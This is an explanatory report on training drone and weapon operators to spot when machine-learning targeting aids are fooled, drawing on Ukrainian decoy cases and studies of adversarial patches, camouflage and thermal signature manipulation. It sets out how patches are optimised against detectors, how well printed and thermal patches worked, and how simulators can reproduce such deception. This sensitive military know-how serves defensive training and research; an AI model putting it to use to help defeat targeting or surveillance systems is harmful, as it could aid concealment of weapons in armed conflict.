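# Training Weapon Operators to Recognise Deception of Machine-Learning Targeting in Simulated Exercises

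## What is the operator being trained to recognise?

A targeting aid is software trained on example images to find possible targets in data from a drone or another sensor. It marks or labels them on a screen, and a weapon operator decides what to do about each one. An adversary can try to mislead the software, for instance with dummy vehicles or camouflage, so armed forces have a reason to train operators to notice when this has happened. Operators can practise this in synthetic exercises, in which a computer simulates some or all of the forces, sensors and terrain. The exercise staff can repeat the same deception many times, and they always know what was actually there.

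A case from the war in Ukraine illustrates the task. In December 2026, Defense Express reported that soldiers of Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher at a Russian position (*Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*). According to the brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, when Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon and first find the dummy in plain view. The real firing position is close by, under much better cover.

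The operators in that account had only their own eyes to rely on. In a similar scene with a targeting aid, a box might appear around the launcher in the drone video, with a label and a high score. The operator would have seconds to accept or reject the mark, because a weapon that has just fired may soon move. The launcher in this example is a decoy, an object made to pass for a real target. A radio or heat emitter can also serve as a decoy.

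Aids of this kind are already in service. *Smart weapons*, a page from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes one that scans drone video in the country's DELTA combat system. By the ministry's own figures, it detects a piece of equipment in 2.2 seconds and finds 70% of the enemy equipment in view. The page also states that a human operator makes the final decision on targets across Ukraine's AI-equipped drones. A second ministry page, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, reports that the system was trained on 5 million labelled battlefield frames and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month.

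### What the software puts on the screen

The core of a targeting aid is a learned classifier, a program that gets its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. Developers give it images in which people have labelled the objects, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of how such programs handle unfamiliar objects, describes what happens afterwards. The program takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with scores for a fixed list of categories. Developers set a threshold, usually the one that works best on test images of those same categories, and the program discards every detection that scores below it. The operator sees each remaining detection as a box, a label and perhaps a confidence score. If an object belongs to none of the categories, the program can wrongly give it a familiar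 label with a score above the threshold, or ignore it. A plywood launcher is such an object unless somebody has added a category for it.

The image may also come from a thermal camera. *YOLOatr* (2025) adapts a widely used detector to military targets in thermal video, the main kind of imaging on ground-based tactical platforms. It notes that large labelled sets of such images are lacking because armed forces keep them confidential. A developer without Ukraine's stock of footage may have few pictures of real vehicles to train on, and presumably even fewer of dummies.

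It is easy but unsafe for an operator to read a score of 0.97 as "97% likely to be a launcher". *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), a paper on software that identifies British mammals in wildlife photographs, reports a test of its model on 48,165 labelled instances in 31 classes. Mean confidence per class was between 0.95 and 0.99, and only 13 detections scored below 0.4. The paper still warns that the score is the model's own certainty, which nobody had yet checked against the truth, and that "a detector can be confidently wrong". The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the high scores describe the model's behaviour on familiar pictures. Decoy builders try to produce pictures that look familiar to the model. The animals were not trying to deceive it, but the warning about confidence scores applies to any classifier of this type.

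The score may depend on the object's surroundings as well as the object itself. *Out-of-the-box* (2025), which tested attacks on detectors of everyday objects, found that even the most confident detections depended partly on the surroundings. If military classifiers behave the same way, and they may not, placing a dummy in a plausible firing position would raise its score.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, Jatho and Kroll (2022) object to the word "recognition" for what these programs do. A person who recognises a target also understands why that part of the scene might be worth attacking, and has some sense of how unsure to be. The software applies learned patterns, and it gives an output even when none of them fits the scene.

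Falin's other example supports them. Russian troops had disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a separate shelter nearby. An aid that labelled the damaged tank "tank" would have been correct. In what follows, a deceived case is one in which the aid is wrong because the adversary misled it, and a sound case is one in which the aid is right. The damaged tank is a sound case by this definition, but it could still mislead the operator, who has to recognise the deception.

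### A mark to reject, a silence to search

Decoys make the aid mark a target that is not there. The operator can examine the mark and should reject it. With concealment, the target is there but the aid shows nothing, so the operator has to search without a prompt and without knowing whether there is anything to find. The dummy Kozerog combined the two, since it was meant to hold attention while the real weapon went unnoticed. An operator who rejects the dummy therefore still has to search for the real weapon.

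Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert, a habit that decoys exploit. They use "reliance" to mean taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is the habit that concealment exploits.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* that compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are right, and reliance on the share of silences that are right. Both shares depend on conditions in the field as well as on the software. Suppose an aid is as likely to mark a dummy as a launcher as it is to mark a real one, and makes no other mistakes. An adversary who sets out one dummy for every real launcher then halves the share of launcher marks that are correct, without changing the software. An aid that finds 70% of targets is silent about the other 30%. The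 Ukrainian figure does not separate misses caused by camouflage from ordinary failures.

People do not keep compliance and reliance as separate as the theory recommends. Wiczorek and her colleagues showed sixty students blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether a 3 was among them. Before each grid, the students saw a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). For some students, the experimenters varied how often green was right, 75% or 95%, and held red at 90%; for the others they did the reverse. The accuracy of the green cue made no difference to compliance with the red one, but the accuracy of the red cue did affect reliance on the green. When red was right only 75% of the time, the students gave the green cue no weight in deciding that an image was safe.

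If drone operators react like this, a run of decoys would also make them doubt the aid when it gives no alert. That might help them find concealed targets, but they would also search a lot of empty ground. The experiment only weakly supports such a specific prediction. Its participants were students who faced no enemy, half of all images contained the target, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, which drone crews seldom do. The students also trusted the cues too little. In every condition, they told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by simply following the cues.

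An operator also cannot always identify a decoy by looking harder. The Washington Post (2022) reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers could be indistinguishable from real ones through a Russian drone's camera. *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* (Ukrinform) cites a Ukrainian official from the same report, who said the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Neither account mentions a learned classifier, so they are evidence only about the image and the people who acted on it. They do suggest that any clue to the deception may lie outside the box on the screen. Falin's remark that the launcher's visibility can itself be part of the trick also suggests this.

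### Why deception is not just another error

Targeting aids make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in aerial images from mountain searches, which involved no deception. The study set each detector's threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms per frame, then kept that threshold at new locations. No detector working by itself stayed within its allowance.

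Ordinary error can also arise between the machine and the person. Jatho and Kroll cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. Its combat system had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter. When asked about the original number, an operator correctly described a descending fighter, and the crew fired on the airliner.

An operator can learn the usual causes of errors like these, such as new terrain, bad weather or a confusing display. But an adversary chooses when and where to deceive the system, and which weakness to exploit. In 2021, a US defence information centre had specialists compile ways to defeat an enemy's machine-learning target recognition. The summary, *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), lists methods ranging from near-infrared light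 to specially made images. The client who requested it was also developing target recognition.

Timing matters because trust changes with experience. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, modelled a person who works through a series of tasks with an AI system. While trust is high, the person adopts the system's output. After a visible failure trust drops, and the person decides alone. The adversary may strike once. A strike on the first task means that the person handles all the rest unaided; a strike on the last means that the system has handled all the others. The expected number of wrong decisions over *n* tasks is then

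- early strike: *e*(attack) + (*n* − 1) × *e*(human)
- late strike: *e*(attack) + (*n* − 1) × *e*(system)

where each *e* is an error rate. Take ten tasks, an attack that always works, and the rates from their simulation, 10% for the human and 20% for the system. The early strike yields 1.9 wrong decisions and the late one 2.8, so a patient adversary does better.

The order reverses when the system is more accurate than the operator. Jatho and Kroll imagine an aid that is right 98% of the time beside a trained human who is right 88% of the time, and ask whether anyone under fire would question it. With those numbers, the early strike leads to about 2.1 wrong decisions and the late one to about 1.2. The adversary gains more from a trick that the operator notices at once, because it makes the operator stop relying on a good aid. These figures are calculated from a simple model that assumes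 attacks never fool the human directly, and Fan and his colleagues ran simulations, not trials with people. Still, they give a reason to worry that training which produces only suspicion might help an adversary. Direct evidence is scarce. Among 9,275 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to 2025, Fan and his colleagues found nine that dealt seriously with the human side.

Both sides also adapt. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the Ukrainian ministry says it keeps training its aid on new data, which improves detection of targets such as tanks camouflaged in forests. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (War on the Rocks, 2026), an essay by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who founded a decoy company, argues that a new false signature probably works only briefly before the other side's software learns it. The essay calls the effect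 of decoys on classifiers a hypothesis, since outsiders cannot observe what those classifiers decide. Memorising existing decoys may teach an operator very little about recognising new ones.

### Practising against a simulated enemy

In an exercise, the staff can observe what the classifier decides. The usual terms for the types of simulation come from the US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Glossary* (2011). *Live, Virtual, and Constructive Training in Modern Combat Aviation*, published by Defense.info, relays the definition of live simulation as real people operating real systems. An example is a crew on a training range with an actual drone and an inflatable launcher. Breaking Defense explains that this counts as simulation because there is no real enemy. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems. The operator sits at a console and a computer generates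 the drone video. In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, real people can enter orders but do not determine the outcome. The boundaries between the three types are loose, and one exercise can mix them all.

The opposing force is whoever or whatever plays the enemy. It may be an instructor who decides where to put the dummy, a unit on the range, or a program that moves simulated vehicles. For this kind of training, it has to mislead the targeting aid as well as manoeuvre and shoot. It has to do so in only some cases, because trainees who meet only deceived cases can score perfectly by always rejecting the aid's output.

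The central difficulty in judging the results is that a higher detection rate can mean either that operators recognise deception better or that they reject more of the aid's output in general. The detection rate is the share of deceived cases in which the operator rejects the aid's output, and a false rejection is a rejection in a sound case. A trainee might reject 3 of 10 deceived cases and 5 of 90 sound ones before the course, and 7 of 10 deceived cases after it. If false rejections are still at 5, the trainee has learned something about deception, but if they have risen to 26, the trainee has only become more likely to reject any output.

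Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell a signal from noise, separates recognising deception from general distrust. Sensitivity is how well an operator can tell cases where the targeting aid has been deceived from cases where it has not, regardless of how suspicious the operator is overall. The criterion is how much evidence of deception the operator needs before rejecting the aid. Training that only makes operators more suspicious lowers their criterion without improving their sensitivity, but it can look successful if the exercise counts only the decoys caught.

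Designers of such training therefore need to work out how an opposing force can simulate deception so that the targeting aid fails in the exercise much as it would in the field. They also need to find out whether trainees get better at spotting deception or only become readier to distrust the aid.

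## How can an adversary mislead a learned target classifier?

An adversary with no access to a targeting aid's software can still change what reaches its sensors. Decoys present false targets, and camouflage hides real ones. Signature manipulation changes how an object appears to radar, heat, radio or acoustic sensors. An adversarial patch is a printed or thermal pattern computed to make the classifier miss or mislabel the object carrying it.

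Decoys and camouflage were designed to deceive people long before the software existed, whereas patches exploit a weakness that people do not share. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, an overview from an investor in technology for US intelligence agencies, cites a 2017 study in which one very small pattern, invisible to people when added to ordinary photographs, made a leading classifier mislabel them with high probability. The usual explanation is that training rewards the use of any regularity in the pixels that helps to predict the label, even one that means nothing to a human. Depending on the deception, an operator may therefore see plainly what the software misses, or may miss it too.

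### Decoys

A decoy is designed to mislead particular sensors. Painted plywood may be enough for a daylight camera. A heat camera shows plywood at roughly the temperature of its surroundings, so a convincing dummy also has to be warm where a real vehicle would be. Radar responds to metal and shape. A radio transmitter can imitate a headquarters without looking like one.

The classifier marks a good dummy as a launcher for the same reason that it marks a real launcher that was not in its training images. It has been trained to ignore small differences between launchers, such as mud, fresh paint or a missing panel. A careful copy may differ from a real launcher no more than this, and the training images contain no information about whether an object can fire.

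A decoy needs less detail at long range, whether a detector or a person is viewing the image, because a distant vehicle covers few pixels and a copy only has to match what those pixels show. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on heat-camera video of nine vehicles, seven of them Soviet-designed military types. They measured its average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Before they attacked the detector, it scored 86% at 1,000 metres and 10% at 4,500 metres.

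In Ukraine, the wooden rocket launchers deceived people, and the dummy Kozerog did so at least briefly. A classifier might well have marked both as targets, but this is a guess.

A person can still notice signs of a dummy that a box drawn around the object doesn't show. A launcher that has driven into position should have left tracks, and a working one needs a crew and supplies. A launcher that is too easy to see may also be suspicious.

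Russian troops presented a damaged tank as the one that had been firing. This could deceive only a person, because a classifier that labelled it "tank" would have been correct.

### Camouflage

Paint, nets and cut branches break up an object's outline and bring its colours closer to those of the ground. They work mainly against cameras that record visible and near-infrared light. An ordinary net may do little to hide a hot engine from a heat camera.

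A classifier misses a camouflaged vehicle when the camouflage hides too much of the edges and contrasts the classifier learned from. The score then falls below the threshold and no box appears. People miss the vehicle for much the same reason, but they can also use what they know about how vehicles behave. For example, wheel tracks that end at a hedge suggest that something is behind it. More training images can help the software, as the Ukrainian defence ministry reports for tanks hidden in forests.

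Large objects are hard to hide with nets. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, point out that crews cannot cover an aircraft quickly, and that a covered aircraft may keep a recognisable outline. They therefore tried to deceive the detector instead.

A computed paint scheme falls between an army's usual paint scheme and a computed patch. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Carnegie Mellon University with a partner from the US Army's research laboratory. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, they used a program to choose the colours of a whole vehicle so that three detectors would miss it in simulated overhead images. To calculate the success rate, they counted the vehicles that a detector missed because of the new colours, subtracted any that it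 newly detected, and divided by the number it had detected before.

With no restrictions on the colours, the success rate was 95.8% in the rendering software used to design the scheme and 70.0% in a second, more realistic renderer. The team then limited the scheme to something a crew could plausibly apply, with coarse blocks, clear windows, and only five colours, all taken from the background. Success fell to 12.7% in the first renderer and 44.6% in the second, which was still better than the 3.2% and 20.2% achieved by random blocks of colour.

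The restrictions also change how the vehicle looks to a person. Without them, the program chose saturated colours, which would presumably make the vehicle stand out to anybody watching the video. A pattern limited to five background colours would look more like ordinary camouflage and might deceive both the person and the software. This is a reasonable expectation, but the study tested no human observers. The detectors it attacked were trained on synthetic images and scored 50% to 63% on real photographs. Versions trained on real photographs scored above 80% and may be harder to mislead.

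The team also tried changing the vehicle's shape without using any special paint. This achieved success rates of 89.8% and 78.9%, but the deformations needed were so large that the team called them impractical.

### Signature manipulation

A signature is whatever a sensor picks up from an object. Radar measures the echo of its own transmission, so a small reflector that sends the signal straight back can produce an echo like a vehicle's. Absorbent material weakens the echo. A transmitter can copy the radio traffic of a unit elsewhere, and a loudspeaker can copy the sound of an engine.

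Decoys can mislead a classifier trained on radar or sound data, just as dummies can mislead an image classifier, because the input resembles the training examples for the class they imitate. The operator may find this deception harder to spot than one in a photograph, because few people can judge an echo or a sound trace by eye. However, the operator can compare sensors. If the radar indicates a truck but the camera shows a metal object on a pole, the operator can conclude that the radar classification is wrong.

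With heat cameras, the adversary can change what the camera records without changing the object's temperature. The heat that a surface radiates is

*M* = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *σ* is a physical constant and *ε* is the emissivity, which describes how readily the surface gives off heat compared with a perfect radiator. Two surfaces at the same temperature can therefore look different. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, built a panel of 24 cells and changed the emissivity of each one electrically. On the heat camera, the darker cells appeared 2 to 3 °C cooler than the others. The panel is both a manipulated signature and an adversarial patch, because a program chose which cells should be dark.

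One experiment suggests that comparing sensors should help against such patterns. Van Lier and colleagues computed patterns to suppress detections in one kind of video, then applied them to video from a different camera or time of day. The patterns cut average precision by 75% to 97% in the conditions they were made for, but by only 2% to 42% elsewhere. Each kind of video had a separately trained detector, so the change of model may partly explain why the patterns had less effect elsewhere.

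Researchers are trying to close this gap. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch meant to work on visible-light and infrared cameras at once, and compares it with three earlier attempts. The patch uses materials chosen from an industrial library for how they reflect light and radiate heat. The tests include vehicle detection and drone images, with detectors that gave unpatched vehicles a confidence of around 0.9. The patch could cover as much as 30% of the box around the target, so a person watching either camera would have a fair chance of noticing it and would be even more likely to notice the vehicle.

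### Adversarial patches

A patch does not have to resemble a real object. Its designer starts with a random pattern. A program pastes the pattern onto pictures of the target, reads the detector's score, adjusts the pattern to lower the score, and repeats this many times. The process resembles ordinary training, except that it changes the pattern and keeps the detector's internal numbers fixed.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a study of patches for heat cameras, write the general objective as an average. Slightly simplified, it is

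*p*\* = arg minₚ Eₓ,ₜ [ *s*( *t*( *x* ⊕ *p* ) ) ]

- *x* is an image that contains the target, and *x* ⊕ *p* is the same image with the pattern *p* placed on the target or near it.
- *t* is a random change in how the camera views the scene: another angle, a greater distance, different light, some blur or noise.
- *s* is the score that the detector gives the target in the changed image.
- Eₓ,ₜ is the average of that score over many images and many such changes.
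- arg minₚ means "the pattern for which this average is lowest", and *p*\* is that pattern.

The average matters because the camera sees a target in the field from changing angles. Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 0.05 from directly above but leaves it at 0.85 from the side, while another gives 0.35 from both. The first averages 0.45 and the second 0.35, so the program selects the second. If the aid shows every detection above 0.4, the second pattern hides the target from both directions, while the first hides it only from above.

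Most designers add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The objective has no term for human observers unless the designer adds one.

The score *s* is specific to one detector, so the adversary needs either that detector or a substitute that behaves like it. How much less effective the attack is with a substitute is uncertain. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* reports drops in average precision of up to 87.86% when the patch designers knew the model and up to 85.48% when they did not. These are best cases, and other studies show large differences between detectors.

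### Aircraft on a screen

The early military work was entirely digital. In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues, most of them at TNO and two at the Dutch defence ministry, pasted patches onto aircraft in about 850 test images taken from Google Earth and satellites. They computed the patches against YOLOv2, a fast detector that was already a few years old. As a control, they pasted random coloured noise of the same size onto the same aircraft, because covering part of an object with anything makes it harder to detect.

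The larger patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft, or 4% of its area. It cut average precision to 5.6%, but the random patch alone had already cut it to 52.3%. The smaller patch covered 1% of the box. Precision fell to 37.8% with the computed pattern and only to 94.0% with noise, which is much cleaner evidence that the pattern itself was responsible. (The team counted the detector's own output on the unaltered images as correct, so the starting point was 100% by definition.)

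Placement and colour mattered too. A large patch beside the aircraft lowered precision to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise in the same place. A small patch lost much of its effect when the team steered the program towards duller colours to make the patch less conspicuous. In that experiment, the patch that best hid the aircraft from the detector was one that a person would probably notice.

Later researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision*, Wise and Plested (2022) limited how far the patch's colours could stand out. They claim that the resulting patches are imperceptible and can still hide large military assets from detectors. Even if they are right and the operator loses the clue that somebody has tampered with the aircraft, the operator can still see an aircraft with no box around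 it.

Even a well-trained operator can correct the software's mistake only if the system displays the image. Adhikari and colleagues describe software that searches large amounts of drone footage and passes its detections to a person, who confirms or rejects them. If the software misses an aircraft, that person never sees it.

A patch can also change a label. Adhikari and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made an image classifier label a military vessel as civilian. An operator would still see that label and could question it. Most of the experiments on aircraft and vehicles instead test patches meant to prevent detection altogether.

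### From digital to printed patches

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches and filmed them from above. They used three cars at two places in Australia, a side street filmed from a tenth floor about 40 metres up and a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park among them. The team knew everything about the detector and had collected hundreds of pictures of each place beforehand, which is close to the best position an adversary could be in.

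They divided the detector's average score for a patched car by its average score for the same car without a patch. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect.

| Place and design | Score with patch ÷ score without |
|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | 0.197 to 0.343 |
| Side street, strips around the car | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Car park, roof patch | 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 |

Such a drop removes the mark from the screen only if the score falls below the aid's threshold. A car that scored 0.9 before would average about 0.18 at the lowest of these ratios and disappear from most displays. At a ratio of 0.746 it would average 0.67, and an aid with a threshold of 0.5 would probably still mark it much of the time. The white car had a ratio of 0.285 in the sunny side street and 0.746 in the sunny car park. The height, the surroundings and the patch all differed between the two places, so the experiment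 cannot show which of them caused the change in ratio.

When the team pasted the designs into pictures of the side street, the strips lowered the score by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. But on the real street, the printed roof patch lowered the score more than the printed strips did.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, examined this reversal. Their digital tests gave the same order, with the strips lowering the score by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%. For the printed patches, they cite and repeat Du and colleagues' measurements in their results table. Together, the two papers therefore provide one physical experiment, with only two measurements of the strips.

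Woo and Lee argue that the strips work by disturbing the car's surroundings, so their effect depends on their exact position relative to the car. That position is always perfect in a digital test, but on a street a slightly misplaced strip, a shadow or a change in the camera's angle can spoil the effect. A roof patch, by contrast, moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is plausible, although nobody in either study tested it by moving the strips.

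On unaltered pictures, their detector's average precision was 56.2%. A computed roof patch lowered it to 6.0%, but a random patch lowered it to 20.0%, so most of the loss came from covering the roof at all. They also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing a patch does not make it better, but this depends on the measure. The roof patch reduced the detector's score by 72.6% when computed without simulated weather and by only 53.8% when computed with it. Yet average precision fell slightly further with the weather-trained roof patch, to 4.1%, and the other two patch designs show the same pattern.

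Both papers attacked YOLOv3, which Woo and Lee acknowledge is not a recent detector. In an exercise, a patch pasted into simulated video may be much more effective than its printed version, and the design that works best on screen may not work best outdoors.

### Changing the video instead of the vehicle

In the most detailed test on military vehicles, Van Lier and colleagues added a faint pattern to the entire video frame rather than attaching anything to a vehicle. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. An adversary could add it only by gaining access to the camera or its video stream. The researchers consider this unlikely, given the security around military systems, but potentially severe.

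The vehicles had driven in circles at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, so the video showed them from all sides and in different parts of the frame. The team used the recordings up to 4,500 metres. In one test, they computed the pattern from vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other distances. Average precision fell from 55% to 7%, and the mean reduction across distances was 88.6%. In a second test, they computed the pattern from an infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV and applied it to the seven other vehicles. Precision fell from 62% to 2%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

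The pattern's 100% reduction at 4,500 metres is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector had found very little at that distance to begin with. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% for both tests, and the detailed results support that figure for vehicle types but not for distances.

The result is also weak evidence of how a printed patch would behave at different ranges. An overlay stays the same size in the frame wherever the vehicle is, but a sheet on a tank looks smaller as the tank gets farther away, and at several kilometres its pattern may blur into a few pixels.

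A human would see almost the same video as before, with the vehicles just as visible. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that trained operators might notice the faint texture that untrained people would miss, but they did not test any operators. They also point out a simpler clue, which is that the pattern suppresses every detection, so an aid that normally marks people and cars as well would suddenly mark nothing.

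### Heat patterns on people

Hu and colleagues report that wearable cold patches had an overall success rate of 92.59% in physical tests against a pedestrian detector. The people stood between 4.8 and 8.4 metres from the camera, and the tests included no military vehicles.

The team took 232 photographs of people wearing the patches at seven distances. They counted a success when the detector's score fell below 0.5 for a person it would otherwise have found. The patches succeeded every time up to 6 metres and 85% of the time at 8.4 metres. The paper attributes the decline to the person appearing smaller in the image. Drones and ground vehicles usually observe from much farther away, and the experiment gives no basis for estimating how well the patches would work at those distances.

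In digital tests, the team computed a separate pattern for each of nine detectors. On the main set of images, the patterns' success rate ranged from 20% against DETR, which relates all parts of an image to one another, to 90% against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The rate against YOLOv3, the detector used in the physical test, was 62%. This is much lower than in the photographs, which suggests that the short distances made the physical test easy for the attacker.

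Chen and colleagues present their work as military, but they too tested it on people, mostly at 2 to 8 metres. A fixed version of their patch succeeded 94% of the time indoors, 82% against vegetation and 53% in urban scenes. Patches computed for a particular background did better against that background, succeeding 91% of the time in the field and 80% in the city. The field patch succeeded 31% of the time when used in the city.

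This is why the panel was given switchable cells, which could change its pattern as the wearer moved. When it showed the appropriate pattern, its success rate was 82% in the field and 56% in the city, lower than that of the fixed patches made for each setting. The abstract's figure of up to 91.55% for switching between patterns does not appear in the results tables. Success again depended on the detector, at 81% against YOLOv5 and 24% against the newer YOLOv8.

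On a heat camera, the patches appear as dark shapes on a warm body. Hu and colleagues asked twenty volunteers to rate how inconspicuous several such patches were, and the team's own scored highest, at 3.6 out of 5. These ratings apply only to the patch, not to the person wearing it, whom the volunteers could hardly have overlooked at such short range.

We cannot tell from the published pedestrian results whether vehicles are easier or harder to hide than people. Vehicles are larger and more rigid, so a pattern should keep its shape more easily, but their engines, exhausts and tracks heat up unevenly.

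### Who is deceived?

A trick can deceive the software, the operator, both or neither. The table includes the wooden launchers and the well-hidden vehicle because people could not recognise them. It is an assumption that a classifier would also have failed.

| Who is deceived | Example | What the aid does | What the operator can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | A car with a printed roof patch, in the tests by Du and colleagues | Shows no mark, or a wrong label | Can see the target, if the raw image is on the screen |
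| The human only | A damaged tank presented as the one that fired | Correctly marks a tank | Has to work out what the tank was doing; the label is right |
| Both | A wooden launcher that looks real through a drone's camera; a vehicle well hidden under nets | Marks the dummy, or misses the vehicle | Little from the image; needs another sensor or other information |
| Neither | A crude dummy; a heat patch against the wrong background | Ignores the dummy, or marks the real target | Should leave the output alone |

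In this report, a deceived case is one that deceives the model, whether or not it also deceives the human. All other cases are sound cases, in which an operator who overrules the aid makes things worse.

A trained operator can help most when an attack deceives only the model, because a person can still recognise the object in the image. A patch that cuts a car's score from 0.9 to 0.2 leaves it looking like a car with a strange sheet on its roof. Training can teach operators to look at the scene before the model's boxes, and to look again at any vehicle the model hasn't marked. Attention is the difficulty, because most of the patches in these experiments stop the model from marking the vehicle, so operators have to search without a prompt, perhaps across several video feeds. The display also has to include footage in which the model has found nothing.

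When a deception fools both the classifier and the operator, looking harder at the same image does not help. Suppose the classifier marks twenty objects as launchers, of which ten are real and ten are wooden dummies, and the operator cannot tell them apart. If training leads the operator to reject half of the marks, the rejected half will contain about five dummies and five real launchers. The detection rate and the false rejection rate both rise to about 50%, so the operator has become more suspicious but no better at recognising dummies.

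Operators need further information to identify a false mark. A heat camera might show that a launcher which supposedly fired a minute ago is cold, or earlier footage might show that it has not moved for a week. The aid may still give it a high score, but the operator now has a reason to reject that mark and keep the others.

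## How can an opposing force play these deceptions in a simulator?

In a simulated exercise, the designers have to build in both the targeting aid's mistake and whatever might reveal it. For example, an operator can notice that a launcher is suspiciously cold only if the simulator models heat. Defense One (2025) reports that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, has recommended adding deception to simulations so that operators practise overriding bad advice. Designers would still need to work out how to make the aid give bad advice realistically.

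Designers can run a real classifier on simulated sensor images that contain the deception and see whether it fails. Or they can script the targeting aid's output without a classifier. A program then looks up each deception's success rate in a table, draws a random number and displays a right or wrong label. The trainee may see the same box either way, but the two methods differ in which errors occur and whether anything in the scene explains them.

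### Running a real classifier on simulated images

A simulator keeps a record of every object and its position. A program called a renderer uses this record to draw what a drone's camera would show, and a sensor model adds blur and noise. The classifier processes each picture as it would real video. To play a deception, the opposing force changes the scene, for example by adding a dummy or putting a printed pattern on a roof.

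Simulators can produce infrared images as well as daylight ones. In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, an older study at Ames Research Center, De Maio and Becker had aviators search for targets through a simulated thermal camera. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes CAMEO-SIM, a simulator designed specifically to evaluate camouflage, concealment and deception. It covers wavelengths from visible light to those that thermal cameras record, so the same dummy can look convincing in daylight and cold in infrared.

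*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) used a radar simulator that searches a vehicle's 3D model for corners that reflect the signal strongly. It produced images at every half degree around each of ten military vehicles and at three viewing angles, or 2,160 images per vehicle. A radar reflector is a corner of this kind, so the same software could presumably draw one standing in a field.

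The main advantage of a real classifier is that its errors depend on the scene. An operator who flies around a patched truck may find that the detection box reappears in the side view, even if the designers never anticipated this.

Patches are also sensitive to how the renderer draws them. A patch computed elsewhere often fails inside a simulator because its designers usually optimise it on flat pictures, without the simulator's light or materials (Phute, Hull and colleagues, *UNDREAM*, 2025). In the simulated scene, its colours change and the detector finds the object after all. An opposing force can't simply reuse published vehicle camouflage either. *ALLUDE* (2026) notes that researchers tie such camouflage to particular renderers and particular ways of wrapping a flat pattern around a vehicle, and that moving it to another system takes manual work.

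Phute and colleagues compute the patch's pattern inside the simulator. Their software adjusts the pattern on scenes drawn by Unreal Engine, the game engine behind many simulators. It uses a second renderer to work out each change because Unreal Engine cannot do this by itself. On their example scenes, one detector's average precision fell from 100% to 6.9%. The attack put no limit on how much the pattern could change, so the result shows only that an opposing force can obtain a patch that works in the simulator.

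Such a patch may do little on a real vehicle. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared how confident two detectors were on the same kinds of object with no patch, with a patch pasted into the picture, and with a printed patch.

| Detector | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

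With the printed patches, both detectors were nearly as confident as before. Other researchers report smaller losses. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), computed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the detector type. This was about 10% lower than in the driving simulator CARLA, a drop the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) also attributes the poor physical performance of earlier vehicle camouflage partly to unrealistic pictures. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that remain effective after printing.

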